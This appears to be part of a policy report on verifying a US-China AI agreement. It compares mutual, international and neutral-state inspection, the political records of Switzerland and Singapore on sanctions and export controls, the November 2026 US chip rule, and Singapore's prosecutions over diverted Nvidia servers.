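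If some trusted part remains, a neutral laboratory could examine it, if the laboratory were good enough to find what an American or Chinese intelligence agency had hidden there. The two powers might not need the laboratory if they took apart devices themselves, choosing them at random from a shared batch. Even perfect devices would leave political problems. *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and it concedes that sovereignty concerns may stop an agreement before technical limits do.

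### A draft agreement that mixes the models

Scher and colleagues have drafted a full agreement that combines national inspectors, an international body and technical devices. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop anyone building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task) until someone knows how to make it safe. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Sixteen H100 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations.

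The United States and China would hold most of the power. They would be the only initial members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could admit others later. An international technical body would track chips, test models and keep the rules up to date, but either country could veto its decisions.

The draft would give national inspectors powers of their own. Before a run in the middle range could start, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve it in writing, so either could block it. The draft also lets the two countries place auditors in selected high-risk organisations, such as former AI research companies. This resembles whole-lab inspection but is limited to the places where banned research is most likely.

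For a challenge inspection, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site, and the inspected and accusing countries would both have to approve the team. The Council would also have to agree, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each power's own intelligence gathering to make up for this. The automatic trigger that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would deal with these vetoes more directly, if the two powers gave them up.

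The draft reserves no inspection role for neutral or non-aligned states. Any state can join, share intelligence, take part in some of the monitoring and request a challenge inspection. The Council can invite selected members to its discussions. A Swiss or Singaporean expert could also serve on a challenge team, because the draft sets no rule about nationality.

The commentary raises another possibility that the draft does not adopt. The parties could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where it could be confiscated or destroyed if its owner withdrew from the agreement. The third country would be a custodian, and would have to be willing to let someone destroy American or Chinese property on its soil.

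One clause requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered, so that each can run its own verification. This fits badly with the case for neutral inspectors, because a Swiss official on the body's staff could not keep a Chinese developer's secrets from Washington. Scher and colleagues think both powers will insist on checking for themselves. If so, a neutral inspector would add to the two countries' own verification but could not replace it.

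### Five points in dispute

Political alignment matters only if the inspector is supposed to be impartial. Nobody expects an American inspecting a Chinese developer to be neutral, and an international staff can mix nationalities, but a third state has to show that it favours neither side. In November, Singapore and eight other countries joined the United States in signing a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Supporters of neutral inspectors have to explain why Beijing should still regard Singapore as impartial.

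Chip diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer or country that the exporting state has barred. A neutral state whose own traders have helped to divert chips may also not be trusted to count them. American inspectors in a Chinese data centre would not raise this doubt, but they would still need help from the countries that chips pass through, so mutual inspection doesn't remove the problem entirely.

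The inspector also needs enough technical experts. The United States and China have the most engineers who understand frontier models, and an international organisation could recruit from many countries. A small state would have to train its own experts, hire them from abroad or limit itself to simpler tasks. Better inspection devices would reduce the number of people needed, but specialists would have to certify them.

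Under mutual inspection, each power can retaliate if the other puts pressure on its inspectors. For example, if Beijing expels American inspectors, Washington can expel Chinese ones. Switzerland could not respond in kind because it has no frontier AI developers to which it could deny access, and both powers could threaten its trade. An international organisation spreads the risk of such pressure across its members, though a large contributor can still cut its funding.

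The remaining dispute is about whom the two governments would believe. Each would trust its own inspectors most, which is a serious advantage of mutual inspection. That advantage lasts until one side accuses the other and other countries have to decide which to believe. A report from a neutral state or an international staff could still help then. But if Washington and Beijing also ran their own checks, each might have made up its mind before the neutral report arrived.

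## How closely Switzerland and Singapore follow American and European restrictions

Switzerland and Singapore both imposed economic measures on Russia in 2022, and neither broke a legal commitment in doing so. But Beijing will probably judge a possible inspector both by its legal status and by how it responded when the United States or the EU wanted others to follow their restrictions. Switzerland and Singapore have similar records on Russia but quite different ones on advanced chips, which matter more for AI inspection.

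### What the law of neutrality covers

The law of neutrality comes mainly from the Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral state may not fight in a war between other states, let either side move troops or munitions across its territory, or supply either side with weapons itself. Private companies may sell arms to both sides, but if the neutral state restricts those sales, it must apply the same restrictions to both sides.

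These rules apply only to wars. They don't stop a neutral state from imposing economic sanctions, condemning an invasion or controlling exports of computer chips in peacetime. Those are policy decisions, and the Swiss government has a lot of freedom in making them. Other countries have recognised Swiss neutrality since 1815, but no text spells out how the government must put it into practice (The Korea Times, *Swiss voters reject tighter neutrality rules that would have curbed NATO cooperation*, 2026).

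Switzerland's Federal Council decided to adopt the EU's sanctions four days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. It had hesitated at first, and *Rossz hírt kapott Orbán Viktor és Vlagyimir Putyin Svájcból*, an article in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, mentions several days of domestic argument. The government reasoned that an economic response to a breach of international law is different from taking part in a war.

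The Federal Council acted under the Embargo Act, which lets it adopt sanctions set by the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe or Switzerland's most important trading partners, but not devise its own. So Switzerland normally copies others' sanctions, and where the UN has not acted, it has mostly copied the EU's. It doesn't copy everything, though. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, an official page for voters, describes the EU's Russia sanctions as "largely adopted".

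Switzerland was much less willing to help with weapons. Under its War Material Act, a government that buys Swiss arms normally has to promise not to pass them on without Swiss consent. In 2022, Germany asked to send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for anti-aircraft guns, and Switzerland refused, citing the Act and its duty to treat Russia and Ukraine equally. Parliament voted in December 2025 to loosen the re-export rules for a group of mostly Western countries, and opponents set out to force a referendum on it.

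The refusal annoyed governments whose sanctions Switzerland had joined only months before. It is probably the best evidence that Switzerland can follow the West on one measure and refuse to on another. A sceptic in Moscow would reply that Switzerland still treated the two sides unequally, because it froze Russian money but merely declined to send Ukraine more ammunition.

### The vote on stricter neutrality

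On 27 September 2026, about 70% of Swiss voters and every canton rejected the Neutrality Initiative, which would have narrowed this freedom. The proposal, backed by the right-wing Swiss People's Party, would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution. It would have barred Switzerland from joining or cooperating with a military alliance unless the country had been attacked or was about to be. It would also have barred sanctions on states at war, apart from those of the UN.

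Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said the result was not a vote against neutrality and that Switzerland would continue to decide on sanctions case by case. The government also remains free to work with NATO. In July it had joined a NATO partnership for buying ammunition, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Switzerland joins NATO ammunition purchasing pact* (2026).

Case-by-case neutrality has a drawback for a future inspector. Suppose Swiss officials were inspecting Chinese data centres when a war broke out over Taiwan. The EU would probably impose sanctions on China, and the Federal Council would have to decide within days whether to copy them. The rejected initiative would have allowed it to adopt only UN sanctions. Népszava points out that China holds a veto on the Security Council, so it could have blocked any UN sanctions against itself. Voters turned down a guarantee against Swiss sanctions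 that China might have found useful, although AI inspections would probably not survive such a war anyway.

Supporters of the initiative thought that Switzerland could be a credible mediator only if it kept a greater distance from wars. Russia sided with them, though perhaps only because it was convenient. Moscow said that the Swiss sanctions had breached neutrality and urged a yes vote, according to Business Standard's *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality in constitution*. In August 2022 it had already refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Russia because, it said, Switzerland was no longer neutral. So a great power that Switzerland sanctions may well stop accepting its services, even if Swiss officials remain honest.

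China has had less to complain about. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua's report on the vote, *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026), quoted Cassis and a range of Swiss newspapers without suggesting that the sanctions on Russia had damaged Swiss neutrality. One news report is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think, but it gives no sign that the government is preparing to dismiss Switzerland as a Western ally.

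The initiative also made an exception that would have let Switzerland act against people using its territory to get around other countries' sanctions. The strictest supporters of neutrality in Swiss politics were thus willing to let the government police the country for the benefit of a sanctioning power. If that is compatible with neutrality, stopping chip smugglers probably is too.

### Switzerland's restraint towards China

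In March 2021, the EU sanctioned four Chinese officials and one organisation over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Switzerland did not adopt the sanctions. This was a political choice, because the law of neutrality applies only in war. China can take it as a sign that Switzerland doesn't automatically follow the EU. Some in Washington will suspect that Switzerland is tougher on Russia than on China because it has more to lose in China, and that it would be just as cautious about accusing China of hiding a data centre.

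Under Switzerland's Goods Control Act, companies need a licence to export listed dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The lists largely follow those agreed in international groups of exporting countries, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement. Switzerland does not appear to have copied the American ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China.

A Swiss company can still fall under that ban. The United States claims authority over its chips after they leave the country, so someone in Zurich who resells restricted Nvidia chips to a Chinese buyer can break American law even if Swiss law allows the sale. Switzerland is therefore indirectly part of the American control system, although it has not joined it.

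### Singapore's sanctions and export law

Singapore rarely imposes sanctions that the UN Security Council has not approved, but it did so against Russia. Foreign minister Vivian Balakrishnan announced the decision on 28 February 2022, the same day Switzerland made its own, and the government published the details on 5 March. It banned exports to Russia of military goods and of dual-use goods in three categories: electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security. It also barred financial institutions in Singapore from dealing with four Russian banks and from helping the Russian government raise money.

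Singapore's government argued that it had to object to Russia's invasion of Ukraine because small countries depend on the rule that larger ones may not invade their neighbours. Singapore chose its own measures, which were narrower than the EU sanctions that Switzerland adopted. They show that Singapore is willing to use export controls on computers and electronics against a great power, though it has imposed nothing comparable on China.

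The permanent basis for Singapore's controls is the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, in force since 2003. Companies need a permit to export listed military and dual-use goods. The Act also covers some goods that only pass through Singapore's port, deals that brokers in Singapore arrange between other countries, and technology sent electronically. Unlisted goods also need a permit if the exporter knows or suspects they are meant for weapons of mass destruction.

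Singapore bases its list of controlled goods on the lists that international export-control groups have agreed on, so an American restriction does not automatically become Singaporean law. A trader can therefore break US export law without breaking Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act. The trader's only crime in Singapore may be something like lying about where the goods are going. Singaporean authorities suspect false declarations in their best-known chip investigation.

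Singapore has nevertheless gone some way towards helping other countries enforce their rules. In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the ministries responsible for trade and for digital development said that they do not condone companies using a connection with Singapore to evade other countries' export controls. They promised to act against those who break Singapore's own laws, as The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reports, but made no such promise about those who evade only American law.

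### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Singapore has also joined the American-led effort to protect AI supply chains. It signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica in December 2025, along with Japan, Australia, South Korea and Israel, according to VOA. The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with mutual prosperity, technological progress and reliable supply chains, and the US State Department said at the time that the aim was not to isolate any country.

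American officials have described Pax Silica more bluntly elsewhere. At a Hudson Institute event in Washington with Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, it was presented as part of an AI race that the United States intends to win against opponents who use supply chains for political coercion. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim as building a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China.

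On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text, which commits them to less than some news reports suggest.

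VOA reported that the signatories would work together to stop the theft or smuggling of AI technologies. The declaration defines sensitive technologies as those whose "theft, illicit transfer, or acquisition by hostile actors" would give someone a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage over the signatories. The definition covers knowledge and software as well as goods. The signatories affirm that safeguarding these technologies is a "shared endeavor". VOA's summary is reasonable because "illicit transfer" would cover most smuggling, although the declaration does not use the word "smuggling". But the signatories did not promise to seize shipments, share customs records or adopt any particular control.

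In the passage most relevant to an inspector, the signatories reaffirm the importance of cooperating on "the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies. The word "respective" means that each country keeps its own policy. Singapore has therefore agreed that helping its partners enforce their rules is important, without agreeing to apply American export law itself. The United States, one of those partners, bans the sale of its best AI chips to China.

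The declaration refers to economic coercion and "non-market policies", which are standard American complaints about China, though it doesn't name China. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* interprets one of the declaration's aims as countering supply-chain pressure from China. The declaration also calls its signatories "aligned partners", which is an awkward phrase for a country that describes itself as non-aligned to have signed, even if the alignment concerns supply chains and not war.

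The signatories also agreed to set up working groups. Five are proposed so far, including one on the security and resilience of AI and another on "safe harbors and supply chain security hubs". It is hard to know how much effect the declaration will have until these groups start work. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean notes that critics have called the initiative non-binding and unfocused, though he thinks it worthwhile.

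Beijing's public response was fairly mild. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines. She added that Beijing and Washington were still in touch about the leaders' meeting. In VOA's account she did not criticise Singapore or threaten any signatory. But she spoke three days before Xi was due to host Trump, so she had good reason to be polite.

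Switzerland did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, and it does not appear to belong to Pax Silica. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (June 2026) lists twenty countries and the EU as members, but not Switzerland. The list may be incomplete, because Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Neither government seems to have announced an invitation to Switzerland. Germany, Norway, Sweden and Finland are on the list, so Switzerland could face pressure to follow other European countries.

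### The American chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November, the day after Singapore signed the declaration in San Francisco, the US Commerce Department named it as one of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of chip diversion, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to these countries now needs an American licence, unless the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

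The change that affects the most countries concerns rented computing power. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in a data centre in, for example, Malaysia. According to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a statement from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the rule should stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the restrictions on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.)

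Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide significant computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 chip scores about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

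This is a low threshold by the standards of AI verification. Scher and colleagues were unsure whether intelligence services could find a data centre with the computing power of 1,000 H100s. The United States is trying to control smaller amounts by requiring private companies to identify their customers.

According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter is expected to obtain and keep records of how the foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. The rule also covers chips already installed. A data centre that starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold needs American permission, and one that was already doing so has 90 days, until mid-February 2027,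 to get a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legality of such earlier deals are contestable.

All these duties fall on companies. Foreign governments don't have to pass a law or sign anything, but the United States is pressuring them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". The department may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the American export-control system. It can also add countries to the list of five. Congress may go further. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) mentions a Senate proposal to compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers.

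Singapore responded carefully. CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* reports that the country's ministries said they were studying the measure and talking to the American authorities about "trusted access" for Singaporean companies. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, made much the same points at a conference in the United States. Neither article reports that the ministries or Teo disputed Singapore's place on the list.

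The rule could also hinder a neutral testing laboratory. To check a training run, a laboratory in Geneva might need to re-run part of a Chinese developer's work on more than 750 H100s or their equivalent. American officials could argue that the laboratory was providing computing power for a Chinese company and needed a licence. In Singapore, a government laboratory might need a licence just to obtain the chips. The United States could solve both problems by writing an exemption into the inspection agreement. Without an exemption, it could stop the laboratory's work by refusing a licence, and China would be right to object to a neutral laboratory under those conditions.

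### Two records compared

| Date | Measure or event | Switzerland | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2003 | Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act | Has its own Goods Control Act | Licenses listed exports and some goods in transit |
| March 2021 | EU sanctions over Xinjiang | Did not adopt them | Imposed no similar sanctions |
| 28 February 2022 | Economic measures against Russia | Adopted most EU sanctions | Announced its own export and banking restrictions, with details on 5 March |
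| 2022 | German request to send Swiss-made ammunition to Ukraine | Refused | Not involved |
| December 2025 | Launch of Pax Silica | Not a founding signatory | Founding signatory |
| 27 September 2026 | Swiss vote on stricter neutrality | About 70% voted no | Not involved |
| 15 November 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Did not sign | Signed |
| 19 November 2026 | US chip rule takes effect | Covered by the worldwide rule on data centres | Covered by the same rule, and most chip imports need a US licence |

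Switzerland went further than Singapore in its restrictions on Russia, but neither has imposed sanctions on China like those the EU adopted over Xinjiang. The clearest difference is that Singapore has joined an American-led group on AI technology and Switzerland apparently has not.

### Can a Pax Silica member inspect China?

One view is that Singapore has disqualified itself as an inspector. It has agreed with the United States that AI technology needs protection from "hostile actors", and American policy aims mainly to keep that technology from China. On this view, Singapore has already helped to decide that China is the threat, so China can't expect it to be impartial. A Singaporean official who found an unexplained gap in a Chinese log might be quicker to suspect cheating than if she found the same gap in an American one.

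The opposing view is that enforcing trade rules and reporting facts are different jobs, and a government can do both honestly. The behaviour of other countries gives this some support. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026 while its trade minister was in Washington lobbying against a bill to restrict Dutch sales of chipmaking machines to China, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). Membership therefore doesn't oblige a government to agree with the United States about China. Similarly, Switzerland had joined the sanctions when it refused its partners over ammunition.

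In both cases, governments resisted their partners over policy. An AI inspector would have to report inconvenient facts about partners and clear rivals of suspicion, and neither case shows a government doing either. The cases only make it plausible that Singapore could be honest.

A bigger problem than dishonesty may be that inspectors find evidence of export violations. Suppose Singaporean inspectors visit a Chinese data centre and count 20,000 chips, exactly as China declared. They notice that 2,000 of them are recent Nvidia models that the United States bars from China. China has kept its promise under the AI agreement, but somebody has probably broken American export law, perhaps by shipping the chips through Singapore. The inspectors have to decide whether to tell Washington.

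If Singapore's inspectors give Washington evidence of smuggled chips, Beijing will conclude that the chip count is also a smuggling investigation. If they keep quiet, Singapore will be withholding evidence from a partner it has promised to cooperate with on enforcement, and Washington might accuse it of tolerating evasion. Inspectors would face this choice even if they reported the number of chips honestly.

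Chinese officials would foresee this problem, and would have a reason to protect the people who supplied the 2,000 chips by not declaring them. Inspections are meant to find undeclared chips, so the prospect of export enforcement could lead China to break an agreement it might otherwise have kept.

Switzerland would face a weaker form of the same conflict. It has made no Pax Silica promise, but the United States has threatened any country that tolerates evasion. Mutual inspection would not help either, because American inspectors would almost certainly report the Nvidia chips. The best solution is probably an agreement under which inspectors may report only what it requires, and neither power may use their findings to enforce export controls. Washington would dislike giving up useful evidence. If it agreed, Singapore could keep quiet about the Nvidia chips without betraying anyone, and its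 signature in San Francisco would matter much less.

Supporters of Singapore also argue that some alignment is an advantage, because the United States would never show its AI developers' secrets to a country it didn't trust. This is partly right, since an inspector from a founding member of Pax Silica would probably worry the US Congress less than one from a country without such ties. But the events of November suggest that alignment earns only limited trust. Singapore signed the declaration on a Sunday, and the United States declared Singapore a diversion risk the next day. Switzerland, which had not signed the declaration, was not on the list.

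Washington may distinguish between Singapore's government, which it trusts, and some of the companies that operate there. Washington was also under political pressure at home. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips*, the Commerce Department was scrambling to show that it was cracking down after reports that it had ignored smuggling. Even so, Pax Silica membership seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for the United States to trust a country with chips, and it gives China a reason for distrust. Membership probably hurts Singapore's case for inspecting both countries' AI more than it helps.

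A bias against China would matter little when inspectors are counting chips on camera with Chinese officials beside them, but much more when a referee must decide whether China's explanation for a missing log is good enough. Singapore's signature would be a serious objection to making it the sole referee. The working groups could make the problem worse by asking Singapore to trace chips that end up in Chinese data centres. Its government would then be looking for those chips on behalf of the United States while promising China that its inspectors were only there to count.

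## What the chip-diversion cases show about Singapore

Since February 2025, Singapore's police have been investigating where restricted American chips went. They have investigated 22 people and companies over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Prosecutors have charged five people and six companies, and no court has yet reached a verdict. A related investigation into the cloud company Megaspeed has led to no charges.

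### How diversion through a hub works

Buyers usually get Nvidia's best chips inside servers from companies such as Dell, Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) and Asus. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, so suppliers ask buyers to state in a signed form who will use the servers. A smuggler therefore needs a company in a country that suppliers trust. The company orders servers, names itself as the end user and takes delivery. It then resells the servers or ships them to a second country, and they may go on to a third.

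Nobody along the route sees all of it. The supplier sees a customer in Singapore, Singapore's customs officers see goods leaving for Malaysia, and Malaysia's see goods arriving from Singapore. Many honest shipments look the same. The company can also order from an office in Singapore and have the servers delivered directly to another country, in which case Singapore's customs officers may see nothing.

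### Billed to Singapore, delivered elsewhere

Nvidia's accounts in early 2025 showed that it had billed 18% of its latest annual revenue to Singapore, making it the company's second-biggest market after the United States, according to *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*, a Reuters report in The Standard. This looked to many people like evidence of smuggling. Nvidia replied that customers "use Singapore to centralize invoicing" and that goods shipped there made up less than 2% of its revenue, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Singapore police bust major ring smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China-based DeepSeek*. For example, a cloud company can pay for chips through its Singapore office and have them delivered to a data centre in Australia.

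That February, Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, and that big companies and the government used most of them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). So out of every $100 Nvidia earned, it billed $18 to Singapore, but more than $17 of that was for goods sent elsewhere.

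For its 2026 financial year, Nvidia reported revenue by where its customers have their headquarters. On that basis, the United States, Taiwan and China made up 98% of sales, leaving at most 2% for Singapore and all other countries, though the chips may well have followed the same routes as before.

The 18% is therefore poor evidence of smuggling, but Tan's figure doesn't rule smuggling out. If a company in Singapore bought chips and had them sent straight to Malaysia under a false declaration, those chips would be among the goods that never arrived in Singapore. Nvidia's figures also cover only sales to its own customers. When Dell puts Nvidia chips in a server and sells it to a Singaporean company, Nvidia may have booked its sale to Dell in another country. An inspector who wanted to count chips would need serial numbers and delivery addresses, because invoices can't show where a chip is.

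### The Aperia prosecution

On 26 February 2025, Singapore's police and customs officers raided 22 sites and arrested nine people. The next day, prosecutors charged three men with fraud. Two of them were Alan Wei Zhaolun, chief executive of the Singaporean technology company Aperia International, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who, according to the police, controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

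The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) records how the minister for home affairs and law described the case to reporters a few days later. He said the police had acted on an anonymous tip-off, which did not come from any government. Dell and Supermicro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. He thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips, and he did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination.

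The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) sets out the prosecutors' allegations in more detail. They accuse Wei, Woon and Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, of falsely telling Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that a company in the Aperia group would be the end user of the servers. They accuse Li of falsely telling Supermicro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out, and that he was an employee there.

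In November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, who held senior posts at Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 deals between May 2024 and February 2025. The servers were worth more than US$100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which draws on Singaporean press reports.

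The number of restricted chips involved is unclear because the authorities don't claim that every server contained them. If each server held eight, a common design, there would be about 7,300. That would be enough to matter under an AI agreement, since Scher and Thiergart's example of a modest cluster that could contribute to a covert training run has 5,000. But if the total price was close to US$100 million, each server cost about US$109,000 on average. Servers with eight of the best chips usually cost much more, so the real number is probably lower.

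| Date | Accused | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | Wei, Woon, Li | First fraud charges |
| 6 March 2025 | Wei, Woon | Two fraud counts each by this date |
| 2 April 2026 | Lim | One count of conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell |
| 1 July 2026 | Lim, Woon | Eight fraud counts and one money-laundering count each |
| 1 July 2026 | Li, Luxuriate Your Life | Two fraud counts each, and three other charges against Li, including fraudulent trading |
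| 6 July 2026 | Wei | Nine new counts, making eight for fraud and three for money laundering |
| 6 July 2026 | Three Aperia companies | Eight fraud counts between them |
| 14 August 2026 | Wei, three Aperia companies | Date set for pre-trial conferences |
| 13 November 2026 | Shi, Superphi, NJ Global Financial | 41 counts against Shi, six against Superphi and 35 against NJ Global Financial, all over the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud |
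| 4 January 2027 | Shi, Superphi, NJ Global Financial | Next hearing |

Wei denies all the charges. At the hearing on 6 July, his lawyers called them "misconceived" and the judge raised his bail to S$1.25 million, according to CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase*. The police have barred the sale of a house that Wei bought for S$55 million, allegedly in part with S$38 million from the fraud. In a statement on 6 July, the lawyers said that the deals had to comply with several countries' rules and asked the authorities to take the "regulatory flux" into account, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*.

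### What prosecutors did not charge

Nearly all the fraud charges that the police have described concern what buyers told their suppliers. The other charges they have described are mostly about what happened to the money. None of these charges is for breaking American export rules or Singapore's own Strategic Goods (Control) Act.

This makes the case easier to prove, because prosecutors don't have to find out where the servers ended up. If Aperia told Dell that it would use the servers itself and then sold them to Superphi, the sales records in Singapore show that the statement was false. For the same reason, a verdict wouldn't establish whether any chips reached China.

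Many reports linked the case to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable AI model had alarmed American investors a month before the raids. A US House committee alleged that DeepSeek got restricted chips through companies in Singapore, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*. Shanmugam said the prosecution was unrelated to speculation about evading American controls, and the police didn't mention DeepSeek in their statements on the charges.

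The alleged victims in Singapore are the suppliers, including Supermicro. But in March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including a co-founder, with helping to smuggle at least US$2.5 billion of AI technology to China. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant. The case may have nothing to do with Aperia, but it is a reason not to treat a supplier's records as neutral evidence in a chip count.

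Singapore chose these charges because it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, meaning those a country imposes without international agreement. It expects companies to take these controls into account when they do business abroad, and it prosecutes companies that break Singaporean law while evading them. Shanmugam said this applies to all of Singapore's trading partners, which would include China, which has its own export controls.

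Prime Minister Lawrence Wong restated the position on 24 November 2026. "We do not enforce America's export controls," he said, adding that the two governments were working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Singapore thus leaves enforcement to the United States but helps American officials do it.

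### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud-computing company, reportedly bought US$4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips between June 2024 and February 2026. The chips allegedly went to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia to serve Chinese customers, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*.

Megaspeed is suspected of helping restricted chips reach China, which would break American law. It is also suspected of renting out computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which the United States did not try to control until its rule of November 2026. The company could have rented out computing power this way without helping any restricted chips reach China.

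Megaspeed denies trading chips illegally and says that inspections by American officials, Malaysian officials and Nvidia found no wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to inventory its chips but has not disclosed how many it owns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, as part of an inquiry into several companies. On 24 June 2025, US Commerce Department agents visited Megaspeed together with Singaporean officers. The home affairs ministry says Singapore first learned then that the United States was interested in the company, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. So American officials had been investigating Megaspeed without telling the Singaporean government.

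The police questioned Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, on the day of the visit and took her passport. They wanted to know whether servers sent to Malaysia had gone on elsewhere, contrary to the company's declarations in Singapore. To find out, they needed records from other countries, particularly from Supermicro. The ministry says Singapore repeatedly asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help and received little.

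Supermicro says it has always responded to Singapore's requests and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to a Reuters report relayed in Soha's *Megaspeed, Singapore nói rõ về các vụ việc liên quan Alice Huang*. Both accounts could be true if Megaspeed bought its servers from a reseller.

In February 2026, the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They returned her passport, and she left the country the same day. They also gave her a stern warning for playing down her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from coming back. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

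The US Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put the company and six related ones on its Entity List, so suppliers now need a licence to sell them controlled American goods and will probably not get one. The listing is an official judgement that chips might be diverted, but neither the United States nor Singapore has announced charges against Megaspeed.

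American intelligence officials also suspect that Huang worked for China's intelligence services, which Beijing denies. The US attorney general said in November that his department had reached no conclusion. Singapore says it did not investigate her for espionage.

### Was the government complicit?

Nothing in either case suggests that Singaporean officials knew about the alleged fraud and allowed it. The police opened the Aperia case without a request from another government, after an anonymous tip that they could have ignored if the government had wanted to protect the trade. They charged the chief executive of a local company with offences that carry up to 20 years in prison, and kept adding defendants for almost two years.

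The timing leaves some doubt about how keen the government was to act. The alleged lies began in November 2023, but the raids came only in February 2025, weeks after American lawmakers had singled out Singapore in a letter urging strict licensing for countries that would not stop shipments to China. Singapore may have taken the tip-off more seriously because of that pressure, but acting late is different from helping smugglers.

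A fairer criticism is that Singapore chose a policy that smugglers could exploit. Its export law allowed traders to send some chips onwards, provided they didn't lie to anyone. The government defends this policy on grounds of sovereignty, and most countries would probably say the same about rules another country imposed unilaterally. An AI agreement would at least remove that objection, because China would have accepted the rules too.

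### How well did Singapore watch the goods?

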